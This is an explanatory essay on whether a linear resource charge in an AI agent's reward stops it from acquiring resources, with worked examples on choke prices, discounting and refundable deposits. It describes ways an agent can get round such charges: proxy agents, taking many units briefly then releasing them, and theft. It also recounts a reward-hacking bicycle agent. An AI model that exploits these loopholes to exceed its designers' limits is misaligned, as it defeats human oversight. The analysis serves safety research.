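# Whether a linear resource cost in the reward removes the instrumental value of acquisition

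## Why agents acquire resources, and what a charge is meant to do

In artificial intelligence, as in economics, an agent is anything that chooses its actions to pursue a goal. A resource is anything an agent can hold or use that widens or improves what it can do, such as energy, money, computing power or tools. Acquisition is any action that increases the agent's supply of resources. Agents with different goals can have the same reason to acquire resources, because resources help with nearly any goal. A resource that matters to an agent only because it serves some further goal has instrumental value, as a train ticket does for someone who wants to reach another city.

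Some writers on AI safety worry that a capable artificial agent would acquire far too many resources. One simple remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the agent's reward for every unit it acquires. Whether this charge entirely removes the appeal of resources depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

### How an agent chooses

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a delivery robot is at a depot with a parcel and a half-full battery. It can leave immediately or fully charge the battery first. It reaches the customer with probability 0.6 on half a battery and 0.9 on a full one. If the battery dies on the way, the parcel never arrives. The robot gets a one-time reward of 10 points for delivering the parcel.

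States are the situations the robot can be in (at the depot with half a battery, at the depot with a full one, at the customer's door, stuck by the roadside). Driving and charging are actions. The points are the reward, a number that the designer attaches to states and the agent tries to accumulate. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, and the only two worth comparing here are driving now and charging first. Because the outcomes are uncertain, the robot compares the policies by expected value, which multiplies each possible total by its probability and adds up the results. Driving now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, and charging first has one of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

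Charging takes time, though, and most formal models give later rewards less weight. They multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. Suppose driving and charging each take one step and γ is 0.9. Driving now is then worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and charging first is worth 0.81 × 9 = 7.29. The optimal policy, the one with the highest expected total, is to charge first. With γ = 0.5, which discounts delayed rewards more heavily, driving now is worth 3 and charging first is worth 2.25, so the optimal policy is to drive now.

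David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes the same elements in general form: a finite set of states, acts that lead from one state to the next, a reward R(s) for each state s, and a discount factor γ. The value of a policy is the expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where s₀, s₁, s₂, … are the states the agent passes through.

The robot's reward has no term for the battery, but the patient robot still spends a step charging it fully.

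### The claim that most goals favour gathering

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, which appeared in a conference volume in 2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One of them is towards acquiring resources. His usual example is a robot that cares only about winning chess games. As he explained in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it forms subgoals of getting both, and these can lead it to break into computers and rob banks.

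The same essay describes how such a system would move resources between its parts until one more unit would add the same amount to expected utility wherever it went. An agent that already makes this calculation for every unit can make it just as well with a charge included.

Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the claim more carefully as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Resource acquisition is the last of the five he lists. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug, and people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling any drive to do it.

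An agent can seek resources even if its reward has no term for them. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. The agent picks the plan with the most expected paperclips, and that plan happens to involve a lot of matter and energy. A designer who introduces a charge therefore adds a new negative term to the reward rather than removing an existing preference for resources. The agent weighs this term against how much the resource would help with the task.

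Bostrom argued that an agent with a modest goal could still have a use for vast resources. For example, a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use the resources of distant stars to compute better uses for the planet and to build stronger defences around it. His most extreme case, given in a footnote, is an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification. Each further test adds less certainty than the one before, but it still adds some, so the agent keeps testing and keeps acquiring the means to test.

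Bostrom attached a proviso to this case: the agent could pursue unlimited acquisition "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". The footnote ends with a similar condition, that the testing continues as long as no alternative action has a higher expected utility. His main text also allows that agents without low-cost means of acquisition may often find it "not cost-effective" to add to what they have. His argument for limitless gathering relies on technology that makes the cost of each further acquisition tiny, and a charge deliberately reintroduces a cost.

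On Bostrom's account, discounting the future is no substitute for a resource cost. If an agent can only reach some resources in 100 million years, the expense of sending a probe at that date is as remote as the benefit, so the discount shrinks both by the same factor, apart from a constant. The same applies to a charge that falls due when the agent acquires the resource. Discounting therefore makes a distant acquisition matter less today, but it doesn't stop a worthwhile acquisition from being worthwhile.

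Philosophers still dispute the convergence thesis. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow applied decision theory to agents with random desires and found biases towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. According to Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Gallow does not count the pursuit of power among the convergent goals. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that it is one, but doubts how much the claim helps to predict behaviour, because an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power until we know the agent's goals. The effect of a charge does not depend on this dispute. It requires only an agent and a resource that helps it, as the battery helps the robot, and such cases certainly exist.

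### Useful and pursued

Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines. The first, which he calls Goal Realization, is that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom infers the second from the first, using the word "implying". Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

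Arbital uses an everyday example to show a similar gap between an action that is better than doing nothing and the best action available. Paying $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco would get a traveller there, but it is a poor plan if another seller charges $400.

A charge can stop an agent from acquiring a resource that would still help it reach its goal. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot deducts 2 points when it charges its battery. Charging first is now worth 7.29 − 2 = 5.29, while driving immediately is still worth 5.4, so the robot drives. Goal Realization still holds, because a full battery would still raise the probability of delivery from 0.6 to 0.9, but Goal Pursuit fails, because the robot doesn't charge. With a deduction of 1, the robot would still charge first, since that would be worth 6.29 against 5.4.

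Thorstad's scruples and the robot's deduction both make the agent give up something useful, but his scruples are about the victims of the robbery, while a fixed deduction per unit depends only on the number of units. A stolen dollar therefore reduces the robot's reward by as much as an earned one. If stealing the dollar is easier, the deduction gives the robot no reason to earn it instead.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, raised an older doubt about building aversions into an agent at all. If designers gave a system a revulsion against changing its own code, he expected the system to treat the revulsion as one more problem to solve, perhaps by building proxy agents to run the modified computations for it. Proxies would likewise let an agent avoid a resource charge that counts only what it holds in its own name, but not one that counts everything the designer meant to include.

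### The linear charge and the scale of the reward

A linear charge is a deduction equal to a fixed price times a number of units:

total reward = task reward − λ × units

The charge λ is the reward the agent loses per unit, and "linear" means that λ is the same for the tenth unit as for the first. The formula doesn't specify whether the agent loses this reward when it gains a unit, for as long as it holds one, or when it uses one up, and these options have different effects.

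Only the ratio of λ to the task reward affects the agent's behaviour. Multiplying the whole right-hand side by any positive number multiplies every plan's expected total by the same number, so the best plan stays the best. An agent with a task reward of 100 and a λ of 1 therefore makes the same choices as one with a task reward of 1 and a λ of 0.01. Tarsney uses the same freedom to rescale when he places all utilities between 0 and 1 "without loss of generality".

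Multiplying the task reward alone, however, makes the charge smaller relative to that reward. In an example from Arbital, an agent wants a button to stay pressed, and for any plan it has, another plan uses up one more star and makes success slightly more likely. Suppose the extra star raises the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. If the pressed button is worth 100, the star adds 0.09 to the expected task reward, and a charge of 1 per star is enough to deter the agent. If the button is worth a million, the star adds 900, and the agent takes it despite the charge.

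The choice of unit matters in the same way. A charge of 1 per joule is the same as a charge of 3.6 million per kilowatt-hour, so "a charge of 1 per unit" is incomplete without the unit and the value of the task. This makes it hard to set one charge for an agent with many tasks, since the same λ will be severe on the small tasks and hardly noticeable on the large ones.

### Three questions in place of one

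The claim that a linear charge "removes the instrumental value of acquisition" can mean at least three things: the agent acquires nothing, it acquires less than it would without the charge, or the resource stops being useful to it. These can differ because a charge can stop an agent from pursuing a resource that would still be useful to it. The robot that faces a deduction of 2 acquires nothing, but if a mechanic offered to swap in a full battery with no delay and no deduction, the robot would accept, because driving off would then be worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 instead of 5.4.

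How much an agent acquires deserves as much attention as whether it acquires anything, because the amount is often what people fear. Thorstad similarly argues that a case for catastrophe has to show how much power an agent would seek, as well as that it would seek some, since most people want a salary, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world.

According to Arbital, an agent with a penalty on its impact and goals it can satisfy with bounded effort might reasonably acquire only the minimum its task requires, but building such an agent takes engineering work, and where that work fails, the usual tendency to acquire resources returns. The minimum is obvious when a robot needs exactly one key to open one door. But when more resources always slightly improve the chance of success, there is no minimum until a charge or some other limit sets one.

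A small model of such a task puts numbers on all three questions. The task is worth U = 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. An agent that holds k units of a resource succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−0.5k). That probability is zero with no units, about 39 per cent with one, 63 per cent with two, 86 per cent with four and 99.3 per cent with ten. It keeps rising but never reaches 100 per cent, so without a charge the agent always gains from one more unit, as Bostrom's paperclip maker does from one more test.

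Now let the agent start with nothing, choose k once before it attempts the task, and pay λ for each unit, with no discounting and no other use for the resource. Its expected total is

100 × (1 − exp(−0.5k)) − λk

and its whole problem is to choose the k that makes this as large as possible.

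## How much an agent buys when resources raise the odds of success

Each further unit helps the agent less than the one before. When the agent holds k units, a little more of the resource adds expected task reward at a rate of 50 × exp(−0.5k) per unit. That rate is 50 with nothing in hand, about 18 at two units and just under 1 at eight, while the charge stays at λ per unit throughout. The agent gains by buying more as long as the rate is above λ, and loses once the rate falls below it, so it should stop where the two are equal:

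50 × exp(−0.5k) = λ, which gives k* = 2 ln(50/λ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and k* is the best amount to buy. The formula applies to prices below 50. At 50 or more, even the first small amount of the resource adds no more than it costs, so the agent buys nothing. The marginal rule is to buy until one more unit adds exactly λ. If the agent can buy fractions of a unit, this rule gives the following figures.

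| Price λ | Units the agent buys | Chance of success | Total charge | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 98% | 7.8 | 90.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 80% | 32.2 | 47.8 |
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Without a charge, the agent would always buy one more unit, but a charge of 1 per unit limits it to fewer than eight. Raising the charge to 10 cuts that by 4.6 units, and the agent still buys three. It stops buying only at a charge of 50, and by then it has also stopped pursuing the task.

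If the task is worth 10,000 instead of 100 and the price stays at 10, k* rises from 3.2 to 12.4 and the chance of success rises to 99.8 per cent. The price at which the agent stops buying rises from 50 to 5,000. Because k* depends on the logarithm of the task's value, multiplying that value by a hundred always adds 9.2 units to the purchase, provided the agent was already buying something.

The same curve appears in research on how long a program should compute before it acts. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, modelled a program whose answer improves with computing time t as 1 − exp(−kt), where k is now the speed of improvement, and subtracted a linear cost of delay, ct. They had in mind medical decisions in which a patient suffers while the clinician waits. In their numerical example, k is 0.1, and the program should compute for 9.16 seconds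 at a cost of 0.04 per second but only 2.23 seconds at 0.08. Doubling the cost also cuts the net value from 0.23 to 0.02. By their formula, the best computing time falls to zero when the cost reaches 0.1 per second.

### The choke price

In economics, the demand choke price is the price at which a buyer stops buying. In Macmillan's *3.2 Price Regulations*, part of a microeconomics textbook, students in a college town buy 20,000 − 1,000P pizzas a month at a price of P dollars, so their choke price is $20. For an agent under a linear charge, the choke price is the lowest λ at which its best plan is to acquire nothing.

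A general formula takes one step. Write G(k) for the expected task reward of an agent that buys k units and uses them as well as it can. Buying k units beats buying none exactly when G(k) − G(0) is more than λk, or, dividing by k, when the average gain per unit is more than λ. Buying nothing is therefore best exactly when λ is at least as large as the average gain for every possible quantity:

choke price = the largest value of [G(k) − G(0)] / k, over all k above zero

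Watkins, in *Critical Prices for Supply and Demand Decisions by Firms Facing Fixed Prices*, derives the equivalent result for a firm that hires labour. The firm follows the marginal rule while the wage is below the highest average revenue per worker achievable at any workforce size, and hires nobody once the wage reaches that level. He adds that the result holds for anything a firm uses in production.

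In the running example, the average gain is highest for very small purchases, where it approaches 50, so the formula agrees with the marginal rule. The formula also applies when resources come only in whole units. In that case, the first unit adds 39.3 points and each later unit adds less, so the choke price is 39.3.

With other tasks, the value of the first unit is a poor guide to what the agent will buy. Suppose a task worth 100 points has no chance of success with fewer than five units and a 90 per cent chance with five or more. For an agent that starts with none, five units are worth 90 points, or 18 each, and no other quantity has a higher average. The choke price is therefore 18, even though a single unit is worth nothing. A designer who looked only at the first unit might wrongly conclude that any positive price would stop the agent from buying. At a price of 10 the agent buys all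 five and comes out 40 points ahead, and at 19 it buys none. There is no price at which it buys two or three.

The choke price also depends on what the agent already owns. If it starts this task with four units, the one missing unit is worth 90, so the choke price is 90. A charge that reliably deters an agent with no units could fail completely once someone has given it most of what it needs.

Horvitz and Breese included a warning about such cases with their rule. If the gains don't diminish steadily, several quantities can satisfy the marginal condition, and the agent has to compare them. Hay, Russell and colleagues proved something similar in *Selecting Computations* (2012) about programs that incur a fixed cost for each simulation they run before making a decision. A program that looks only one simulation ahead never runs a simulation that the optimal program would skip at the same point,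 but it tends to stop too early because it often takes more than one result to change a decision.

### Goals that grow with resources

The agents so far have a task they can finish, or nearly finish. A paperclip maximizer doesn't. Suppose each unit of steel yields paperclips worth 3 points, and that the millionth unit yields as many as the first. An agent that buys k units gets 3k − λk, or (3 − λ)k. At a price of 2.90 it earns 0.10 on every unit, so it takes all the steel there is. At 3.10 it loses 0.10 on every unit and takes none, and at exactly 3 it is indifferent. With proportional returns a linear charge has no middle setting: below the choke price it doesn't reduce acquisition by a single unit. (A charge that rises with the quantity, or a cap, would behave differently.)

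The economist Joshua Gans found a result of this form in a model of the paperclip story. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, imagines an economy in which anyone can seize the holdings of anyone weaker. An AI can spend resources on becoming more powerful, and doing so brings it the holdings of the next person up the ladder. If those holdings exceed the cost of the extra power at every rung, the AI climbs to the top and takes everything. The cost in his model is resources used up, where a charge would be a deduction from reward, but the comparison at each rung is the same. (He goes on to argue that the AI might hold back for another reason, which is that any power-gathering AI it built to help would be as hard to control as the first AI is for us.)

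Gans also considers why a paperclip maker would want everything. With a given technology, it can use certain metals but not most other things. However, it can invest in technology that makes more kinds of matter usable, and it keeps investing until one more unit of resources put into technology brings back exactly one unit. Returns that level off under today's technology may therefore not level off for an agent that can change the technology.

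Some goals have an infinite choke price, at least in theory. In *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (Qian, 2026), the value of a stock of resources E grows as K ln E, where K measures how much the agent's goals depend on the resource. An extra unit is worth K/E, which grows without limit as E approaches zero. An agent that starts with nothing would therefore buy some of the resource at any price. Under a linear charge it would buy K/λ units, so doubling the price halves the purchase but never reduces it to zero. This result requires the logarithm to hold all the way down to zero. An agent that starts with 10 units and has K = 100 has a finite choke price of 10. Qian also says that the theory doesn't cover goals with thresholds or goals that an agent can fully satisfy.

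### Checking, spares and insurance

In Bostrom's example, a machine built to make 32 paperclips keeps acquiring resources after the task seems done, because it can always check its work once more. A resource cost handles this case rather well. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a forum post about the example, proposed one that would also apply to any agents the machine made to act for it, so that it would have no reason to keep checking past a certain point.

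That point depends on the stakes. Suppose the finished task is worth 100 and there is a 1 per cent chance of an unnoticed mistake. Each test uses one unit of computing power and halves the remaining risk of a mistake. The first test is worth 0.5 points, the second 0.25, the third 0.125 and the fourth 0.0625. At a price of 0.1 the agent runs three tests, and at 0.5 or more it runs none. If the task is worth 10,000, the agent runs nine tests at a price of 0.1 and stops testing altogether only when the price reaches 50. In general, if each test uses one unit, the choke price for checking is the value of the task times the chance of a mistake times the share of mistakes that a test would catch and fix.

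If each test subtracts a fixed positive amount from the reward, the agent eventually stops testing, because all the tests together can't be worth more than the risk they remove. Hay and colleagues proved more generally that if each computation subtracts c from the reward, the expected number that an optimal program runs is at most the value of perfect information (learning the truth outright) divided by c. For the task worth 100, perfect information would add 1 point, so with c = 0.1 the bound is ten tests, and the agent runs three. The bound applies only to the average, and in some problems with evenly balanced evidence an optimal program has a small probability of exceeding any given number of computations, though it eventually stops with probability one.

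A charge for resources can make an agent stop acquiring them early only if the agent may accept some doubt to reduce the charge. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) distinguishes a program that is charged for computation from one that does exact search. The first continues exactly when some further computation lowers its total expected loss, while the second must continue until it has a certificate that its answer is right. A charge can affect which computations the second program chooses, but the program still can't stop without the certificate. Likewise, an agent required to be certain can't stop early to reduce the charge.

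Another commenter on the forum post pointed out that the machine would probably make more than 32 paperclips, since redundancy helps. A resource cost deters making spares less easily than it deters testing. Suppose the agent must buy one unit of wire per paperclip and gets 100 points if at least 32 paperclips are sound. Each paperclip independently has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, and the agent can't inspect them. If it makes exactly 32, its probability of success is 72.5 per cent. Making 33 raises that to 95.7 per cent, 34 to 99.5 and 35 to 99.96.

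The average gain per paperclip is highest, at 2.93 points, when the agent makes 34, so 2.93 is the choke price. The agent makes 34 paperclips at any price between 0.43 and 2.93, and none above 2.93. No price leads it to make exactly 32, because each of the two spares adds more to the expected reward than the average paperclip does. Any price high enough to make the spares not worth making would also make the whole task not worth doing.

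Insurance against rare events is usually much easier to deter. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that a power cut ruins the task, and a backup generator made of 20 units of equipment would remove the risk. If the task is worth 100 points, the generator adds 0.1 points, or 0.005 per unit, so almost any charge deters the agent from acquiring it. If the task is worth a million points, the generator adds 50 points per unit, and the agent acquires it despite most charges, as it did the extra star in Arbital's example.

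### The newspaper seller

Inventory theory has dealt with linear unit costs for a long time, and nobody there expects them to remove the wish for stock. Its standard problem is about a newspaper seller who must order copies before knowing how many customers will come, and who can't sell leftovers the next day. *Quantum-Enhanced Simulation-Based Optimization for Newsvendor Problems* (2024) gives the usual form. The seller buys each copy at c and sells it at s, demand is a random number X, and the expected profit from ordering q copies is the average of s × min(q, X) minus cq. The best order is

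q* = F⁻¹((s − c)/s)

where F⁻¹ turns a probability into the level of demand that X stays at or below with that probability. Put less formally, the seller keeps adding copies until the chance of selling the next one, times its price, equals what it costs.

Suppose a seller charges 5 per copy and demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The best order is 80 copies if each costs 1, 20 if each costs 4, and 2 if each costs 4.90. It falls to zero only when the cost reaches the selling price. The cost determines the size of the order, just as λ determines k* in the running example, but a cost that leaves any margin seldom reduces the order to zero.

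Very cautious sellers are an exception. *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018) studies a seller who knows only summary figures about demand and chooses the order that does best under the worst distribution consistent with them. When the profit margin is a small enough share of the selling price, this seller orders nothing, because the worst case includes a real chance that no customer comes. An agent that judged resources by their worst-case benefit would likewise have a lower choke price than one that judged them by their average benefit. This supports using charges, but only for agents that reason this way, and the agents in this model maximize expected reward.

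### Setting the price above the choke price

A designer could reply that none of this matters much, because every example except Qian's has a finite choke price and λ can be set above it. This is a good answer for agents that can do their job with the equipment they already have, since the designer loses little by setting λ very high. The delivery robot facing a deduction of 2, for example, still set off with its parcel.

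The trouble is that the choke price isn't a property of the resource that someone could look up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the underlying point that the value of resources depends on the alternatives and on the cost of obtaining and using them. In the running example the choke price is the value of the task multiplied by 0.5, the rate at which the resource works, so it moves whenever either number does. We have already seen the stakes raise it from 50 to 5,000. If the agent finds a technique that makes each unit twice as effective, the choke price doubles to 100, and an agent that bought nothing at a price of 60 now buys half a unit. (At a price of 10 the same technique makes it buy less, 2.3 units instead of 3.2, because it needs fewer.)

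An alternative to buying can instead lower the choke price. Suppose the agent can use a method that requires no resources and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Buying now has to beat 60 points instead of zero, so the choke price falls from 50 to about 6.6. If the method later stops working, the choke price returns to 50. Suppose a designer had tested the agent while the method was available and chosen a price of 10 because it stopped all buying. Once the method failed, the agent would buy 3.2 units at that price. These results also assume that the resource has no effect on later charges. An agent may pay more for equipment that reduces them.

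The harm from a misjudged price depends on the shape of the returns. If the true choke price is 50 and the charge is 49, the agent in the running example buys 0.04 units, which hardly matters. In the task that needs five units, the agent buys all five if the charge is 17 instead of 18. The paperclip maximizer takes everything if the charge is 2.90 instead of 3. A slightly low price is as bad as no price for open-ended goals, which are the ones that worry people most.

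Guessing high when setting the charge is safer, but a charge that is too high stops the agent from making some useful purchases. Economists call the benefit lost when a rule prevents worthwhile trades a deadweight loss. In the textbook's pizza town, an $8 price ceiling cuts sales from 10,000 pizzas a month to 6,000, and buyers and sellers lose $12,000 a month in benefit.

Suppose each unit the agent takes does 1 point of harm to other people. Nobody receives the points deducted from the agent's reward, so the designer cares about the expected task reward minus that harm. With a penalty of 1 point per unit, the agent acquires 7.8 units and the designer is left with 90.2 points. A penalty of 10 leaves 76.8. A penalty of 50 leaves 0, because the agent acquires nothing and no longer attempts a task that was well worth the harm. The best penalty for the designer equals the harm, and at that level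 the agent still acquires resources.

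## Charging for purchase, holding, use or change in stock

In the running example, the agent buys once and attempts its task once, so the timing of the charge hardly matters. It starts to matter when equipment lasts longer, as most does. A processor, for example, can run for years after an agent acquires it.

A linear resource charge can reduce an agent's reward in several ways, which resemble the ways a city that wants fewer cars might charge for them. A purchase charge applies once, when the agent gains a unit, like a tax on car sales. A holding charge applies at every step while the agent has the unit, like an annual fee for owners. A use charge applies when the agent consumes the unit, like a tax on each kilometre driven. A charge on the change in stock is a deduction when the stock rises and a credit when it falls, like a deposit that the city refunds when the owner hands the car in.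 All four are linear, but they create different incentives. For example, people have a reason to keep an old car under a sales tax but to get rid of it under an annual fee.

### Purchase charges and patient agents

Suppose a processor earns an agent b points per step, starting one step after the purchase and continuing forever. A point that arrives n steps from now is worth γⁿ today, so at the moment of purchase the processor is worth

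γb + γ²b + γ³b + … = γb/(1 − γ)

A purchase charge deters the agent only if λ is at least the choke price. With b = 1, the choke price is 9 when γ is 0.9, 99 when γ is 0.99 and 999 when γ is 0.999. A charge of 50 therefore deters the first agent, but the second still gains 49 points by buying, and the third gains 949.

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) describes two interpretations of the discount factor that help explain these numbers. The first treats (1 − γ)/γ as an interest rate, which is about 11 per cent per step at γ = 0.9, 1 per cent at 0.99 and 0.1 per cent at 0.999. The agent in effect compares what the processor earns per step with the interest on the purchase charge. On a charge of 50, the interest for the three agents is 5.6, 0.51 and 0.05 points per step respectively, while the processor earns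 1 point. The second interpretation treats 1 − γ as the chance at each step that something outside the agent's control ends the process, such as a person switching off a robot. On that reading, the agent can expect to collect from the processor for 9, 99 or 999 more steps.

This makes a purchase charge fragile, because designers often choose γ for reasons unrelated to resources. Dewanto and Gallagher call a discount factor "artificial" when it is part of the solution method rather than the task. Designers add one, for instance, to keep infinite sums finite or to reduce noise in the estimates that guide learning. Moving γ from 0.99 to 0.999 for such a reason also raises the choke price for a lasting resource tenfold.

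The effect is much weaker for things that wear out. If the processor fails after ten steps, the choke price is 5.9 at γ = 0.9, 9.5 at 0.99 and 9.9 at 0.999, and it never exceeds 10, however patient the agent is. A purchase charge therefore works best on fuel, spare parts and other short-lived things, and worst on land, money and durable machines.

A charge on purchase also doesn't apply to resources the agent already has, and it can make the agent less willing to give them up. Suppose an agent needs a crane on one day in every hundred. If it gives the crane back after each job, it is charged λ again the next time it needs one. There is no charge for keeping the crane, so the agent keeps it, and nobody else can use it for the other 99 days.

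### Holding and use charges

Now replace the purchase charge with a deduction of r points at every step in which the processor earns its b points. The value of acquiring it becomes

γ(b − r)/(1 − γ)

The discount factor affects the size of this expression but not its sign, so the agent declines the processor whenever r is at least b. (If the first payment is due at purchase, one step before the first earnings, the threshold is γb instead, which is 0.9 at γ = 0.9 and 0.999 at γ = 0.999.) A designer who uses a holding charge still has to know what a unit earns per step, but no longer has to know the agent's discount factor.

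A holding charge also applies to the agent's original stock. If the agent can release processors without penalty, it gives up every one that earns less than r. It also returns the crane after each job if the penalty for fetching it again is small.

A holding charge does less to prevent brief use on a large scale. Ignoring discounting, the total charge is the same for holding 1,000 processors for one step as for holding one processor for 1,000 steps. If an agent can do something very valuable with 1,000 processors in a single step, a charge high enough to stop it from keeping even one indefinitely may not stop it from taking them all for that step. So r is little help to a designer who worries about the most an agent ever controls rather than how long it controls it.

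A use charge deducts reward when the agent consumes a unit. The deduction usually comes at the same time as the benefit, so the discount factor again drops out of the comparison. But a resource can be valuable to an agent that will probably never consume it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a power cut that would lose an agent 100 points, and a spare battery would prevent the loss. On a single occasion, without discounting, the battery adds 1 point of expected reward, so a purchase charge of 1 is enough to deter the agent from buying it. A use charge of 60 is not enough, because it applies only if the power fails, and the agent would then still be 40 points better off than without the battery. Having the battery therefore still adds 0.4 points of expected reward. The use charge has to reach 100 to remove the battery's value.

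A use charge is a sensible way to reduce consumption, but it does little to prevent hoarding. The charge is also zero when use doesn't consume the resource, as with land, a software licence or a password.

### When only the long-run average counts

Some agents don't discount future reward and instead maximize average reward, which is the total over n steps divided by n, as n grows without limit. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) observes that "optimal policies ignore transient reward" in this case, meaning reward that the agent collects only on the way to its long-run pattern of behaviour.

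A purchase charge for a lasting processor is a transient negative reward. After n steps the agent has earned nb − λ, or b − λ/n per step, and λ/n shrinks towards zero. With b = 1 and a charge of a million points, the average after a billion steps is 0.999. In the limit it is exactly 1, as it would be without the charge. No finite purchase charge therefore affects whether this agent acquires the processor. A holding charge reduces the average to b − r, so it deters the agent at the same level as before.

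The agent neglects one-time rewards as well as one-time charges. The delivery robot's reward of 10 points for its one parcel would also average out to zero. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that every policy has an average reward of zero in any task that ends, when the ending is modelled as a final state in which the agent stays forever and earns nothing. The criterion can't rank policies for such tasks and makes sense only for work that continues, such as running a factory. In a factory, the agent disregards a purchase charge only if it pays the charge once for something that lasts. A machine that wears out every ten steps costs λ/10 per step to replace, so if it earns 1 point per step, the choke price is 10.

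Blackwell optimality is a finer criterion that takes transient rewards into account. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every discount factor between some threshold and 1, excluding 1 itself. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite decision process has a discount factor below 1 beyond which any policy that is optimal under discounting is also Blackwell optimal. In the processor example, this threshold is λ/(λ + b), and every agent with a higher discount factor buys the processor. With b = 1, the threshold is 0.99 for a charge of 99 and 0.999999 for a charge of a million.

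A one-off charge still affects what a Blackwell-optimal agent chooses. It refuses a processor that earns nothing, and it takes whichever of two otherwise identical processors has the smaller charge, while an agent that considers only average reward is indifferent in both cases. But the Blackwell-optimal agent won't accept a lower long-run average reward to avoid the charge, because every Blackwell-optimal policy is also average-optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses this fact in its proofs.

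This matters in practice because learning methods for continuing tasks commonly set γ close to 1 to approximate average reward, as *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) notes. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. If they are right, a purchase charge has the least effect on the agents that cause the most concern.

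### The refundable deposit

A designer might try to fix the crane problem by refunding the charge when the agent gives a unit back. The agent then loses λ of reward for each unit it gains and gets λ back for each unit it releases, as with a bottle deposit. A theorem from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, shows how much effect such a charge has.

The theorem concerns reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. Shaping can go badly wrong, as it did in an experiment that Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle, and rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent therefore rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres and collected the reward on every lap.

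Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and each time the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. They proved that this leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were, whatever potential the designer chooses. They also proved that an addition of any other form may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

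The first part is easy to check for a bounded potential and a γ below 1. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each term after −Φ(s₀) is added at one step and subtracted at the next, so the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

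People who use shaping want this result, because they want faster learning of the same behaviour. Someone who designs a charge wants the behaviour to change, and a charge of this form can't change it. The refundable deposit comes close to having this form. Let k be the number of units the agent has now and k′ the number it has at the next step, and set Φ = −λk. The shaping term is then

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = λk − γλk′

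The deposit adds −λ(k′ − k) to the reward, which is λk − λk′. Splitting that into the shaping term and a remainder gives

deposit = (λk − γλk′) − λ(1 − γ)k′

The part in brackets does not affect which policies are optimal, by the theorem. The remainder is a holding charge of λ(1 − γ) per unit on the next step's stock, and this charge approaches zero as γ approaches 1. A deposit of 100 points has the same effect on which policies are optimal as a holding charge of 10 points per step at γ = 0.9, 1 point at 0.99 and 0.1 points at 0.999.

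With a refundable deposit, the agent loses only the difference between the deposit and the discounted value of the refund. At γ = 0.99, an agent that pays a deposit of 100 and gets it back ten steps later receives a refund worth 90.4 at the time of payment, so it loses 9.6. An agent that means to keep a unit forever never collects the refund, so its choke price is still γb/(1 − γ). An agent that wants the unit only briefly is much harder to deter with a refundable deposit than with a purchase charge. Suppose a processor is useful for a single step and earns 1 point in it. At γ = 0.99, a purchase charge of 0.99 deters the agent, but a refundable deposit has to reach 99.

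In a task with a fixed end and no discounting, the deposits and refunds add up to λ times the change in stock from start to end, however large the stock gets in between. An agent that starts with ten processors can take a thousand more, run them until just before the end and then release them, for a net charge of zero.

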